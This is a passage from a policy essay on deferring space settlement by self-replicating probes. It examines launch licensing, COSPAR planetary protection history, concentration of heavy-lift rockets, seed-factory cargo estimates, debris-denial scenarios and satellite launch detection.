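On paper, China has closed the gap that Swarm used. Its 2002 rules on civil launches require a permit for any launch from Chinese territory and for any launch abroad of a spacecraft owned by a Chinese person or company. Officials may refuse a project that threatens national security or interests, or that conflicts with foreign policy or China's treaties. Beijing could therefore use existing rules to impose a deferral on private Chinese companies wherever they launched, but the rules would not restrain the Chinese state itself.

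The proposed EU Space Act would cover foreign operators that sell services in the EU. The European Commission published its draft in June 2025, and it will not be binding until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text. The draft, which would apply from 2030, sets common rules on collisions and debris, cybersecurity and environmental impact, but does not address interstellar missions or self-replication. A deferral of space settlement could still use the same approach to foreign operators. A company launching an interstellar probe would probably need European customers for its other business, and it might value access to the European market more than one unusual contract.

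The United Arab Emirates passed a space law in 2019 that, like the American and Luxembourg laws, lets companies own the resources they extract in space. Luxembourg requires a company to get government authorisation before its mining mission, and the Emirates regulates space mining through permits, so officials in both countries have an opportunity to ask whether the mining machines can copy themselves. The American law grants the property right without saying which agency must approve the mining. As a result, the United States, which has the most capable rockets, has the weakest check of the three on what its miners do after launch.

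### How far a flag of convenience would help

In shipping, a flag of convenience is a registration in a country chosen for its lenient rules. Jordan warned Congress that oppressive regulation may drive space companies to register abroad for the same reason (*Director Jordan Testifies on OSC's "Space Commerce Certification"*, 2026). Swarm is only a partial example because it launched abroad but remained an American company. If it had also reincorporated abroad and used foreign ground stations, the FCC would have had much less power over it.

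Registering in a lenient country is less effective in space than at sea, because a registry cannot put anything into orbit. A Luxembourg company that books an American rocket still goes through the FAA's payload review, which covers foreign payloads. Few countries can launch heavy cargo, and an American company that moved abroad to find a more willing launch country would also need export permits for its hardware and designs.

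The risk is therefore greatest when the launching state does not check the payloads it launches. Launching states could remove much of this risk by refusing any payload until the owner's home government had approved it in writing. India could easily have applied this rule, which would have kept the SpaceBEEs on the ground. The rule would not help if the home government approved the probe, or if the launching state wanted to launch it.

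## Planetary protection as a precedent

Governments already restrict some space missions to prevent harm that might be irreversible. Planetary protection is a set of rules to keep spacecraft from carrying Earth life to other worlds or bringing harmful material back. The rules have shaped missions for more than sixty years, though mostly without legal force, and their founders expected to need them only until scientists had learned enough. They are the closest existing model for deferring space settlement, but some of the conditions that make them work are absent for interstellar probes.

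### Article IX and the COSPAR policy

The legal basis for planetary protection is Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty, reproduced in the ILA American Branch's *Article IX* (2023). It requires states to act "with due regard to the corresponding interests of all other States Parties". They must explore other worlds without causing "harmful contamination" or damaging Earth's environment with material they bring back. A state that has reason to think its planned mission could interfere harmfully with other states' peaceful activities must consult them before going ahead. A state with the same concern about another state's mission may request consultation.

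Under Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty, a government worried about a rival's self-replicating probe could request consultations but could not demand a halt. The treaty does not define "harmful contamination". The ordinary meaning of the phrase might cover a factory that turned a moon into copies of itself, but in practice states have applied it to microbes and organic material. *Beyond Planetary Protection?* considers Article IX as a foundation for a wider environmental law of space.

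The detailed rules come from the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body founded in 1958. NASA adopted planetary protection policies in 1963 and COSPAR followed a year later, according to the National Academies' *The Goals, Rationales, and Definition of Planetary Protection* (2017). COSPAR's current policy (2026) describes the standard as "voluntary and non-legally binding", but it gains force when a government or space agency adopts it. NASA's *Planetary Protection* makes compliance mandatory for the agency's own missions, while private American missions are subject to the FAA's payload review.

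COSPAR sorts missions into five categories, according to where they go and whether they land or return.

| Category | Missions | Examples | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Any mission to a body of no direct interest for the origin of life | Mercury, Io, some asteroids | Documents and care over the flight path |
| II | Any mission to a body of interest where contamination is unlikely to spoil later research | The Moon, Venus, comets | A short plan and reports, sometimes a list of organic materials |
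| III | Fly-bys and orbiters of bodies that contamination could spoil | Mars, Europa | Clean assembly and a low chance of crashing |
| IV | Landers on the same bodies | Mars, Europa | Limits on microbes, sometimes sterilisation |
| V | Any mission that brings material back | Mars (restricted), the Moon (unrestricted) | Sealed containment if the material might hold life |

The categories don't depend on what a machine can do once it has landed. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for a Dyson swarm starts with self-copying machines on Mercury, which COSPAR puts in Category I, so the policy would require little more than paperwork for them. The policy also doesn't assign a category to planets around other stars.

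### A restraint whose end date keeps moving

In 1964 COSPAR called for "all practical steps" to keep Mars free of Earth life until scientists had searched it satisfactorily for life. Like a deferral of space settlement, this was a restraint meant to last until more was known. The National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection* describes the numerical limits COSPAR gave engineers. A lander had to have less than a 1-in-10,000 chance of carrying a single living organism. An unsterilised orbiter or fly-by craft could have at most a 3-in-100,000 chance of hitting the planet by accident.

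Limits like these make sense as a budget for a finite number of missions. The astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman assumed in 1965 that 60 landers and 30 other craft would complete the search. With that many missions, COSPAR's limits add up to about a 0.7% chance that any of them would bring a living organism to Mars. In 1969 COSPAR replaced the limits with a single allowance, a 1 in 1,000 chance of contaminating a planet during the "period of biological exploration," which it expected to run from 1968 to 1988. Each spacefaring nation got a share of the allowance.

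To show that a mission stayed within its share, planners multiplied a chain of factors:

P_c = N₀ × R × P_S × P_I × P_R × P_g

Here P_c is the probability of contamination, N₀ is the number of organisms aboard before cleaning, and R is the fraction that survives cleaning. The other factors are the probabilities that an organism survives the flight, that the craft hits the planet, that the organism escapes the craft, and that it then grows.

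Suppose a lander carries 300,000 organisms, one in ten survives the flight, and one in ten of those escapes. In 1978 the US National Research Council put the chance of growth at Mars's polar caps at 1 in 10 million. With that estimate, the risk of contamination is 0.03%, and baking the lander until only one organism in 10,000 survives reduces it to 3 in 100 million. If growth were a thousand times likelier, the unbaked lander's risk would be 30%. Between 1964 and 1978, estimates of the chance of growth varied by as much as ten orders of magnitude, so the calculated risk depended mostly on which estimate a planner used.

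In 1984 COSPAR stopped using this calculation as its main test and adopted the categories. In 1992 the National Research Council judged that Earth microbes were very unlikely to spread on Mars, but that contamination could still distort the results of later experiments looking for life. The limits have since depended on whether a lander will look for life or enter a "special region" where Earth microbes might grow.

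| Date | Standard | Period it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Less than 1 in 10,000 that a lander carries a living organism | Until a satisfactory search for life |
| 1969 | At most 1 in 1,000 that a planet becomes contaminated, shared among nations | 1968 to 1988 |
| 1994, still in force | At most 300,000 spores on a Mars lander's surfaces, or 30 if it looks for life | 50 years from each launch |
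| January 2026 | Less than 1 in 10,000 that an Earth organism reaches a part of an icy world warmer than −28°C | 1,000 years from the start of this century |
| September 2026, proposed | At most 1 in 10,000 that a Mars mission causes contamination, shown by modelling | 50 years |

By the end of 1988, no one had finished the search or sent people to Mars. COSPAR now counts 50 years from each launch, so the restraint lasts as long as missions continue. The period for the Viking landers, launched in 1975, ended in 2025, and a lander launched in 2026 starts one that runs to 2076.

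NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, wants to change how planetary protection works. In a directive printed in full in *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman* (Cowing, 2026), he argues that the rules grew stricter while human exploration fell behind schedule, and that the "original 50-year" period is now ending. That timing fits Viking but not later missions. He ordered NASA to use a limit of 1 in 10,000 per mission while it prepares recommendations, due in December 2026. Missions searching for life keep their present requirements. On 29 September, COSPAR's planetary protection panel endorsed a similar modelling approach for Mars as an alternative to counting spores (Cowing, 2026, *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update*). COSPAR's Bureau still has to approve it.

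The proposed limit is not entirely new, because COSPAR's spore limits already came from a target of 1 in 10,000. The evidence would change, though. A mission team could use a model to argue that it meets the limit, and its estimate would again depend on the chance of growth, which made the old calculations so unreliable. NASA has recruited an outside team called M-FORCE to make new estimates of the chances of release, survival and growth from more than 60 years of Mars data. According to Cowing (2026), *NASA Establishes Mars Forward Operational Risk and Contamination Evaluation (M-FORCE) Tiger Team*, the team had three months, from September to November.

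### Viking, Apollo and Beresheet

To comply fully, technicians cleaned each Viking lander to no more than 300,000 surface spores, then baked it to reduce the number to about 30. Spores sealed inside parts were harder to kill. In tests at 125°C, killing 90% of the spores took 10 to 30 minutes on bare metal but 210 to 300 minutes inside plastic. A 10,000-fold reduction requires four such steps, which would take at most two hours on bare metal and 14 to 20 hours inside plastic.

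Electronics had to survive three 36-hour treatments at 145°C, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory tested nearly 43,000 parts to find ones that could. NASA's *When Biospheres Collide* (2015) quotes Viking manager Bob Polutchko as saying that the requirements "made every component a brand new development", but NASA met them. Most of its Mars landers since Viking have been in Category IVa, which requires the cleaning that Viking underwent but not the baking.

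The Apollo programme did much worse at protecting Earth. NASA feared that the Moon might harbour microbes, so it planned to quarantine the Apollo 11 crew, their samples and their spacecraft. Scoles's *Cosmic luck* reports that Dagomar Degroot, an environmental historian at Georgetown University, found these precautions inadequate. The capsule vented air as it came down over the Pacific, recovery crews opened the hatch at sea, and the laboratory that received the samples also had breaches. "The quarantine protocol looked like a success only because it was not needed," Degroot writes, as quoted in IFLScience's *After Returning From The Moon The Apollo 11 Crew Quarantined*.

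NASA lists Apollo 11, 12 and 14 as restricted returns and Apollo 15 to 17 as unrestricted. It lifted the restriction because of new evidence, and supporters of a deferral would want theirs to end the same way. But NASA got the evidence by bringing the samples to Earth, so it had already taken the risk. An uneventful record is also weak evidence that a rule works, since a ban on something nobody can yet do, such as building interstellar probes, would never be broken.

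Private cargo exposed a different weakness in 2019, when the Israeli lander Beresheet, operated by SpaceIL, crashed on the Moon. It carried a small archive from the Arch Mission Foundation, an American non-profit, containing thousands of dried tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive long periods without water. The foundation had added them late without telling the officials who approved the mission. The public learned of them months after the crash.

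The damage was probably negligible, since tardigrades cannot grow or breed on the Moon without liquid water. The Moon's Category II status allowed carrying them but required documentation. Oversight failed because officials did not know the tardigrades were aboard, even though SpaceX launched the lander from Florida, where American licensing applied. Software is also easy to hide. A company could describe a probe's robots truthfully and leave out the program that would make them build copies of themselves.

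### Crews and samples from Mars

Crewed missions to Mars will test the rules much harder than any robotic mission has. COSPAR says its goals should not be relaxed for crewed missions, but it concedes that a crew on the surface cannot do everything inside sealed systems. It calls for robots to scout unexplored sites first, a way to quarantine the crew, and one crew member with primary responsibility for the precautions. *Planetary Protection Knowledge Gap Closure Enabling Crewed Missions to Mars* (Spry et al., 2024) finds such principles insufficient to guide mission design. A NASA presentation calls astronauts "biogenerators" and rates the contamination threat from crewed missions as orders of magnitude greater than that from robotic ones.

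NASA's interim directive on crewed Mars missions was due to expire on 30 September 2025, and staff were still working out its replacement as that date approached. Isaacman's directive now cites human exploration of Mars as a main reason to loosen the planetary protection framework. A deferral of space settlement could come under the same pressure once someone can launch a settlement probe.

COSPAR's rules require a spacecraft returning samples from Mars to keep anything unsterilised sealed. If the container may have failed and nobody can sterilise the contents, the craft "should not be allowed to return to the Earth or the Moon", so the mission must abandon its samples, however much they cost to collect.

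This rule is untested because no mission has yet brought a sample back from Mars. NASA's Perseverance rover has collected rock, but Congress declined in its 2026 budget to support the agency's existing plan to return it to Earth. China plans to launch its own sample-return mission, Tianwen-3, around 2028. Chinese experts sit on COSPAR's panel and helped write the policy, but it does not bind their government.

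### Is the protection worth it?

Alberto Fairén and Dirk Schulze-Makuch criticized the rules in *The Overprotection of Mars* (2013). They argued that meteorite impacts have thrown rock from Earth to Mars for billions of years, and that some of it probably carried microbes. If Earth life can survive on Mars, it has probably arrived already, and if it cannot, cleaning spacecraft protects nothing. They also argued that the rules add cost and discourage missions to the places where life is most likely.

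Catharine Conley, then NASA's planetary protection officer, and her predecessor John Rummel rejected this. In a second exchange in 2017, Fairén and colleagues urged NASA to search the special regions with its existing robots before astronauts arrived and contaminated those regions. Rummel and Conley replied that their critics had not shown that clean spacecraft were unaffordable, and that a contaminated robot could make it impossible to tell Martian life from microbes it had brought from Earth.

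The meteorite argument is weaker than it looks, because a microbe can ruin an experiment just by being on the instrument, even if it never grows on Mars. The European Space Agency's cost figures support the defenders of planetary protection. According to the Hebrew-language article *Towards Crewed Missions* (Blizovsky, 2026), the agency said in April 2026 that planetary protection made up as much as about 5% of the cost of landing its Rosalind Franklin rover and under 1% for its Trace Gas Orbiter. Those figures leave out missions that nobody proposed because the requirements for a special region were too demanding. The critics' case is stronger there, and a deferral would cause more hidden losses of this kind, since it would affect only missions that did not fly.

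A NASA review board under the planetary scientist Alan Stern took a middle position in 2019. It considered the rules outdated for an era of private and crewed missions, and recommended lighter treatment for most of the Moon and much of Mars, with strict protection for the zones most valuable to the search for life. *New Approach For NASA Missions to Prevent Contaminating Mars with Earth Life* (Cowing, 2021) summarises a 2021 National Academies report that set out criteria for looser limits at some Martian sites. Setting the boundaries of such zones requires knowledge that may have to come from the missions the rules restrict.

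### What a deferral could copy

The easiest part of planetary protection to copy is the way COSPAR turns scientific advice into practice. Long before states agreed on a protocol, an expert panel could publish a standard for self-replicating probes, space agencies could adopt it for their own missions, and licensing officials could apply it to private ones. Few participants would be needed. NASA's *Restructured COSPAR Planetary Protection Policy Recently Released* (2024) lists a dozen space agencies and national scientific bodies behind the policy, including those of the United States, China, Russia, India and Europe.

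The practice of putting the burden of proof on the mission would also carry over. COSPAR now presumes that a mission to an icy world needs strict controls unless its team shows otherwise. For samples from small bodies, it asks six questions, such as whether the body has never had liquid water, and one confident "yes" is enough to avoid containment. Regulators could likewise presume that any probe able to stop at another star and mine there can copy itself, unless its builders identify an essential part that the probe could never make.

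Measuring compliance is harder. Any competent laboratory can repeat COSPAR's test for spores, which involves heating a sample to 80°C for 15 minutes, keeping it at 32°C for 72 hours, and counting what grows. But the National Academies note that such methods can miss as many as 99% of the microbes in a population, so the count is an agreed proxy for contamination. For a probe, inspectors could measure the share of its own parts that it can make. There is no equivalent test for the goals of the AI aboard, and the history of the growth estimates suggests that a calculated probability would be an unreliable substitute. Stone's estimate of the chance that a star system starts a galactic disaster is at least as uncertain as those estimates.

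The comparison is weakest on self-interest. A space agency that contaminates Mars spoils its own search for life along with everyone else's, so it has good reason to keep its spacecraft clean even when nobody checks. A state or company that sends out the first self-replicating probes may gain territory that nobody can take back. Scientific pride and peer review would be poor protection against that temptation, and spending 5% of a mission's budget on planetary protection is weak evidence of how much governments would give up to preserve a deferral.

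Planetary protection can also tolerate some violations. Each mission is allotted a share of a total acceptable risk, and one contaminated lander can exceed its share without necessarily ruining Mars. This approach assumes that a mission's risk does not grow after launch, which is false for a self-replicating probe. A single fast probe of this kind could defeat a deferral completely, so the voluntary compliance that has been tolerable for Mars would be too weak.

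The rules for Mars also seldom stop a mission, because engineers can clean the spacecraft, change its path or choose another landing site. A deferral would be more like the moratoria on seabed mining and on messages to aliens, since the builders of some probes would have to wait, perhaps for decades. It would be somewhat closer to the Mars rules if builders could change the design instead of waiting, so that a probe dependent on chips from Earth could leave now under light conditions, like a Category II mission. That would satisfy scientists who want to see another star system up close, but not those who want to settle one.

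## Heavy-lift rockets as a point of control

Licences and treaties can hold back a settlement mission only if governments can keep its cargo on the ground. Controlling rockets looks like the best way to do this, because everything that leaves Earth needs one and few organisations can build large ones. The largest, called heavy-lift rockets, can put roughly 20 tonnes or more into low Earth orbit. If every settlement depended on them, a deferral would need the cooperation of only a few governments and companies. This dependence nearly holds for colonies of people. A small self-replicating factory may already be able to launch on a smaller rocket, and settlements will no longer depend on heavy-lift rockets from Earth once industry in space can build and launch its own craft.

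### Who launches what

American companies made 181 of the world's 329 attempts to reach orbit in 2025, and SpaceX alone made 170, according to Payload's *2025 Orbital Launch Attempts by Country*. SpaceX's lead was larger by spacecraft mass. It launched 82% of that year's total, more than eight times as much as the next provider, according to *Global Orbital Space Launches*, an annual count by the consultancy BryceTech.

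| Country | Launches, 2025 | Share | Satellite tonnage, January to late September 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 193 | 59% | 1,811 | 85% |
| China | 93 | 29% | 215 | 10% |
| Russia | 17 | 5% | 59 | 3% |
| All others | 22 | 7% | 36 | 2% |
| World | 325 | | 2,121 | |

The launch counts come from BryceTech and differ from Payload's partly because BryceTech treats Rocket Lab, which launches mainly from New Zealand, as American. The tonnage comes from *Satellite statistics* on Jonathan's Space Pages, which the astronomer Jonathan McDowell maintains. He puts the world total for 2025 at a record 3,194 tonnes, and the American share that year was also 85%.

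These shares overstate how indispensable SpaceX is, because most of what it launches is its own Starlink satellites. All other providers combined carried about 490 tonnes in 2025, so a customer that SpaceX turned away would have alternatives.

There are few heavy-lift rockets. The United States has Falcon Heavy, Vulcan, New Glenn, Starship and NASA's Space Launch System. China has Long March 5, Russia has Angara A5 and the ageing Proton, and Europe has the larger version of Ariane 6. They fly from fewer than ten places, including Cape Canaveral, Starbase in Texas, Wenchang on the Chinese island of Hainan, and Kourou in French Guiana. Orbital rockets of all sizes use roughly two dozen sites.

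Starship, the largest heavy-lift rocket, is still in testing. It first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, after thirteen suborbital flights, as Boyle (2026) reports in *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*. On a second orbital flight in November, it released 26 satellites, and the launch tower's mechanical arms caught the returning upper stage, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test* (2026). SpaceX has yet to recover both stages from one flight because it diverted the booster to a splashdown.

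Jeff Bezos's company Blue Origin has not flown its New Glenn rocket since one exploded during a test firing in Florida in May. EconoTimes' *Blue Origin Targets January 2027 for Next New Glenn Flight, Reuters Reports* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the company is aiming to fly again in January 2027. China is developing a much larger rocket, Long March 10, for its crewed Moon programme. CGTN (2026) reports that one flew a low-altitude test in February and that a ship recovered its first stage from the sea.

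A rule that covered only heavy-lift rockets would miss most launches. Falcon 9 made 165 of SpaceX's 170 launches in 2025, and it lifts about 17.5 tonnes when SpaceX recovers the booster, just under the heavy-lift threshold. China's new reusable Long March 10B lifts 16 tonnes, according to Newsgd. A deferral would therefore have to cover medium-lift rockets too, which would mean checking more companies and many more launches.

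### How much a settlement has to launch

Human settlement needs an enormous amount of cargo. The International Space Station weighs about 420 tonnes and took more than 40 assembly flights, and its crew of about seven still depends on regular deliveries. Elon Musk, SpaceX's founder, has estimated that a self-sustaining city on Mars would need about a million tonnes of cargo. At the 2025 rate, the world would need more than 300 years to launch that much into low orbit, not counting the propellant for the trip to Mars. Favourable departure dates for Mars come only every 26 months. A government that controlled the large rockets could stop such a project at almost any point over several decades.

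Stopping launches to Mars would be cruel once several thousand people lived there, because they could die without supplies. Governments would have to decide before the first families left whether to block settlement, when the project still looked harmless.

A factory run by machines needs far less cargo from Earth. In 1980 a NASA study group that included Robert Freitas, who designed the self-reproducing probe, proposed a lunar factory that would weigh about 100 tonnes and copy itself in about a year. Metzger and colleagues (2013), in *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization*, calculated that 12 tonnes of equipment, landed over about 20 years, could be enough. The first machines would make crude parts under remote control from Earth, and each generation would make a larger share of the next. The 12 tonnes would grow to 156 tonnes of industrial equipment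 on the Moon, and 41 tonnes could grow to as much as 40,000.

Equipment sent to the Moon also needs a lander, and propellant to get there and brake. Each tonne of cargo landed takes about six to fifteen tonnes in low Earth orbit, depending on the design, and the table uses ten.

| Seed factory | Mass on the Moon | Mass in low orbit | Falcon 9 launches (17.5 tonnes) | New Glenn launches (45 tonnes) | Starship launches (100 tonnes) |
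|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metzger and colleagues, minimum | 12 tonnes | 120 tonnes | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Metzger and colleagues, faster growth | 41 tonnes | 410 tonnes | 24 | 10 | 5 |
| NASA study, 1980 | 100 tonnes | 1,000 tonnes | 58 | 23 | 10 |
| Freitas's SEED | 443 tonnes | 4,430 tonnes | 254 | 99 | 45 |

The Starship column assumes SpaceX's target of 100 tonnes. At its 2025 rate, SpaceX launches 120 tonnes in about three weeks and 1,000 tonnes in five and a half months. The other providers together could have launched the smallest seed four times in 2025. In *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), Forethought researcher Fin Moorhouse puts the current launch price at about $1,000 a kilogram. At that price, launching the smallest seed would cost $120 million and launching NASA's version would cost $1 billion. Many companies could afford either, though developing the machines would cost far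 more.

Nobody has built a seed factory, so all of these mass estimates could be badly wrong. AI might design a lighter one, but every estimate below 100 tonnes relies on shipments of parts that the factory cannot yet make, and it may need those shipments for longer than its designers expect.

A small seed is also easy to split across launches. Seven Falcon 9 flights over two years, under several company names, would look like ordinary lunar business. Launch companies already check what they carry, but mainly to protect the rocket and the other cargo, so they would notice a bomb more readily than a robot arm that could build another.

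Dependence on imported parts gives governments some time, because officials who misjudged the first shipment could refuse the next one. They would have this option only until the factory could make everything it needs. Metzger and colleagues allowed about 20 years for that, but AI engineers working around the clock might shorten it a great deal.

### When industry in space launches its own craft

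A factory on the Moon could launch its own craft with far less energy than a launch from Earth. According to Moorhouse, a kilogram needs about 2.8 megajoules to escape the Moon's gravity, while reaching low orbit from Earth takes about 32 megajoules before counting air resistance and the weight of fuel.

The Moon has no air to slow a fast projectile, so a launcher there would not need rockets at all. An electromagnetic track could accelerate cargo along the ground until it reached the Moon's escape speed, about 2.4 kilometres per second. At 100 times Earth's gravity, which robust machinery can survive, the track would have to be

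length = (2,400 m/s)² ÷ (2 × 981 m/s²) ≈ 2,900 metres

Launching a tonne would use at least 780 kilowatt-hours, slightly less than an average American home uses in a month. Leaving a small asteroid takes even less energy, because its gravity is so weak that a craft could drift away at walking pace.

Exponential growth would make the change abrupt. A 12-tonne factory that doubled in mass every year would outweigh everything the world launched in 2025 after about eight years. Until then, it might look like a small mining camp. The lunar factory in the NASA study would pass the 2025 launch total in five years.

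To stop departures after that, a government would have to inspect or disable machinery on the Moon or among the asteroids. It could still send its own craft to do so, but the side with more industry in space would then have the advantage.

### What is closing the window

Cheaper launches are weakening control over rockets. Moorhouse estimates that the price per kilogram will fall by about 23% a year if the number of launches keeps growing by about 30% a year. At that rate, the price would be about 2% of its present level after 15 years, and the launches for the smallest seed in the table would cost about $2.4 million. Prices may fall more slowly because SpaceX has little reason to pass its savings on to customers while it has no serious competitor.

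Blue Origin may become that competitor. Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin to add new Florida launch pads* (2026) reports that the company is building a plant that could make up to 150 New Glenn upper stages a year and wants capacity for several flights a week by the end of the decade. These stages are for a larger version of the rocket, which Blue Origin expects to lift more than 70 tonnes. If all 150 flew full, they would carry about 10,500 tonnes a year, over three times what the world launched in 2025. Wall's *Rocket megadeal* (2026) reports that Amazon ordered 120 New Glenn launches on 3 December 2026. New Glenn has been out of service since May and could easily miss all these targets, but the order gives Blue Origin a reason to keep building.

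China recovered an orbital booster for the first time in July 2026, on the maiden flight of Long March 10B. According to *China's long march to reusable rocketry hits another milestone* (Billings, 2026), only SpaceX and Blue Origin had developed such rockets until then. The same month, the Indian company Skyroot made its country's first private orbital launch (Milbank, *July 2026 Space Business Review*, 2026). Skyroot's rocket is far too small to carry a lunar factory, but small rockets will matter if seeds ever shrink towards the 30-gram payload that Armstrong and Sandberg imagined.

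Orbital data centres could increase traffic much more. Solar panels in the right orbit are almost always in sunlight, so several companies want to put AI computers there. Google plans to test two prototype satellites by early 2027, and Musk has talked about launching a million tonnes of AI satellites a year, around 300 times the total mass launched in 2025. Even a tenth of that would make inspection harder. The 120 tonnes needed for a small seed factory equal almost 4% of the mass launched in 2025, but would be only about 0.1% of 100,000 tonnes. They would also be hidden among similar cargo, because a seed factory needs solar panels, radiators and processors too.

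Some companies are working on lunar manufacturing too. Blue Origin has made solar cells from imitation Moon soil, and Musk has described factories on the Moon that would build satellites and launch them electromagnetically. None of this is close to a self-sufficient industry. But lunar manufacturing is the step most likely to end governments' control over departures, and it already has commercial backers, who would regard a deferral as a ban on their business plan.

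A deferral that relies on rockets would therefore have to start early, before launch becomes cheap and crowded.

### Using control to shut out rivals

A company or government that can refuse launches can refuse them selectively. SpaceX, which launches most of the world's cargo to orbit, has also owned the AI developer xAI since February 2026. A deferral would require SpaceX to refuse to launch its competitors' seed factories and to forgo building its own, but it would have a strong commercial interest in doing only the first. The American government could enforce both through launch licences, but other countries would reasonably ask whether American officials would be as strict with an American company as with a Chinese or European one.

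Restricting launches for others has backfired before. In the early 1970s the United States agreed to launch Symphonie, a Franco-German communications satellite, only if its owners did not compete commercially with the international operator Intelsat. The condition strengthened the French argument that Europe needed its own rocket, and Ariane first flew in 1979. If states suspect that a deferral is a cover for one country's monopoly, they will build their own heavy rockets, leaving more launchers for the deferral to control. Promising to carry any cargo that passes inspection, whoever owns it, would weaken that motive.

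A country could also try to block its rivals physically. Moorhouse examines whether someone could send a self-sufficient factory into space and then fill low Earth orbit with debris so that nobody could follow. He models a rocket that flies through a uniform cloud of fragments. The expected number of fatal collisions is

E = n × σ × v × T

where n is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, σ is the rocket's cross-section, v is the speed of the fragments relative to it, and T is the time it spends in the cloud. The chance of getting through is e^(−E).

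With today's debris, each square metre of spacecraft suffers a fatal hit about once in 100 billion seconds. For a rocket with a cross-section of 100 square metres that crosses the debris in 500 seconds, the expected number of fatal hits, E, is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, or one loss in two million launches. A satellite is in much more danger because it stays in the debris for years. Even if a severe chain reaction of accidental collisions made the danger 500,000 times greater, E would be 0.25. About 78% of rockets would get through, so each successful departure would cost about 28% more.

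Deliberate debris could be far worse. If an attacker released millimetre-sized pellets and each hit were fatal, E would be about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ for every kilogram released. At an E of 10, only one launch in 22,000 would get through. Reaching that level would take about 58,000 tonnes of pellets, or nearly 400 Starship flights at the 150 tonnes per flight that Moorhouse assumes. His figures of 6,000 tonnes and 40 flights are ten times too low because he made an error converting kilograms to tonnes.

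The corrected figure of 58,000 tonnes makes the plan look much harder, since it equals about 18 years of the world's launches at the 2025 rate. Moorhouse also thinks the real requirement would be 10 to 1,000 times higher than his worst case. Thin metal shields break up small fragments before they reach a spacecraft, tiny pellets soon fall back to Earth, and other countries could attack the launch sites while the flights were under way. Throwing Moon rock at Earth would not help much, because the rock would swing past instead of settling into low orbit unless something slowed it.

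Some of this reassurance depends on today's launch rates. If rockets carried a million tonnes a year, they could launch 58,000 tonnes in three weeks. The attacker would also have more direct options. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* points out that militaries have probably already considered how to shoot down missiles while their engines are still burning, and the same weapons could hit a rocket on its way to orbit. Bombing launch pads would be simpler still.

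Moorhouse briefly considers a benign version, in which countries agree to surround Earth with debris because they cannot verify what others are launching. He thinks this is very implausible. It would also be a poor way to enforce a deferral, because the debris would destroy the satellites that watch for missile launches and check arms agreements, and nobody could clear it promptly once governments decided that settlement was safe.

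### A comparison with AI chips

AI policy already uses advanced chips as its control point, and their supply chain is narrower than rocketry's. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the leading chips, whereas around a dozen countries have put satellites into orbit on their own rockets. But chips are easier to smuggle than rockets and keep working wherever they end up, while other countries can usually see a rocket launch.

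Control over chips also lasts longer than control over launches. An AI developer needs new chips every year to keep up, so exporters can tighten the rules after a mistake. A complete seed factory has to leave Earth only once, so tightening launch rules afterward would not stop it.

Controls on chips could strengthen controls on rockets, because chips are among the hardest parts for a seed factory to make. A government could approve a mining mission but limit the number of processors aboard, so that the factory could not build many more robots without another delivery from Earth. The limit would weaken as the factory became able to make cruder chips, since robots that dig and weld do not need the chips used to train the best AI models.

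## How launches are detected and which could be missed

States could enforce a deferral by controlling licences and rockets only if they could detect launches that violated it. The major powers can almost always detect launches from Earth. They are much worse at learning what a rocket carries, and they would struggle to spot a small craft that set out from elsewhere in the solar system.

### Leaving Earth

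An orbital rocket burns its propellant in roughly ten minutes, and its exhaust glows brightly in infrared. American satellites have detected launches by that glow since 1970. The first type, built for the Defense Support Program, gave warning of missile launches, space launches and nuclear explosions until the Space Force retired the last two satellites in September 2026, as Albon reports in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (2026).

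Its successor is the Space-Based Infrared System. One of its sensors scans the whole globe continuously while another monitors chosen areas, according to the Department of Defense (2023). The satellites register any large source of heat, including fires and plane crashes, according to *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*, a page by the think tank CSIS. In January 2020 they detected more than a dozen missiles that Iran fired at American forces in Iraq. An orbital rocket burns several times as long as those missiles did. Russia also has warning satellites, and American officials say China does too.

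Rockets are also loud at frequencies too low for people to hear. The stations that listen for nuclear tests under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty picked up roughly three-quarters of the thousand or so space launches between 2009 and mid-2020.

Once a payload reaches orbit, radars and telescopes can track it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Almanac 2025 Space Systems* (2025) describes an American radar on Kwajalein, a Pacific atoll, that can track an object the size of a beach ball more than 36,000 km away. The same network includes nine telescopes at three sites around the world. Most launching states also announce their launches so that aircraft and ships can avoid falling stages. More than 140 countries, but not China, have joined the Hague Code of Conduct, which asks them to notify one another before they launch.

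Governments have lost or hidden satellites, but in the best-known cases the launch itself was public knowledge. In 1990 the space shuttle Atlantis released a secret American satellite that soon seemed to have broken up. Amateur observers in Europe found it intact that autumn, then lost it again when it changed orbit. In May 2014 Russia declared three satellites from one launch. American trackers listed a fourth object as debris until it started to manoeuvre, and Russia later acknowledged it as a satellite.

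The American government has not officially explained what happened to Zuma, a secret payload that SpaceX launched for it in January 2018. Officials told reporters that Zuma had failed to separate from the rocket and had fallen back to Earth. Scott Tilley, an amateur, searched for its radio signals and instead found a NASA satellite that had been silent for twelve years.

Official records contain little information about what a payload does. A UN convention requires states to register their space objects and give each one's "general function". Russia usually describes its military satellites as "intended for assignments on behalf of the Ministry of Defence". The public catalogue could list a seed factory as mining equipment while giving its orbit accurately.

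### Past Earth orbit

The signal a radar gets back falls with the fourth power of distance, because the pulse spreads out on the way to the target and the echo spreads out on the way back. The Kwajalein radar can detect an object the size of a beach ball at 36,000 km. The Moon is about 10.7 times as far away, so the same object there would return an echo about 13,000 times weaker. To be detected at that distance, an object would have to be some 45 metres across.

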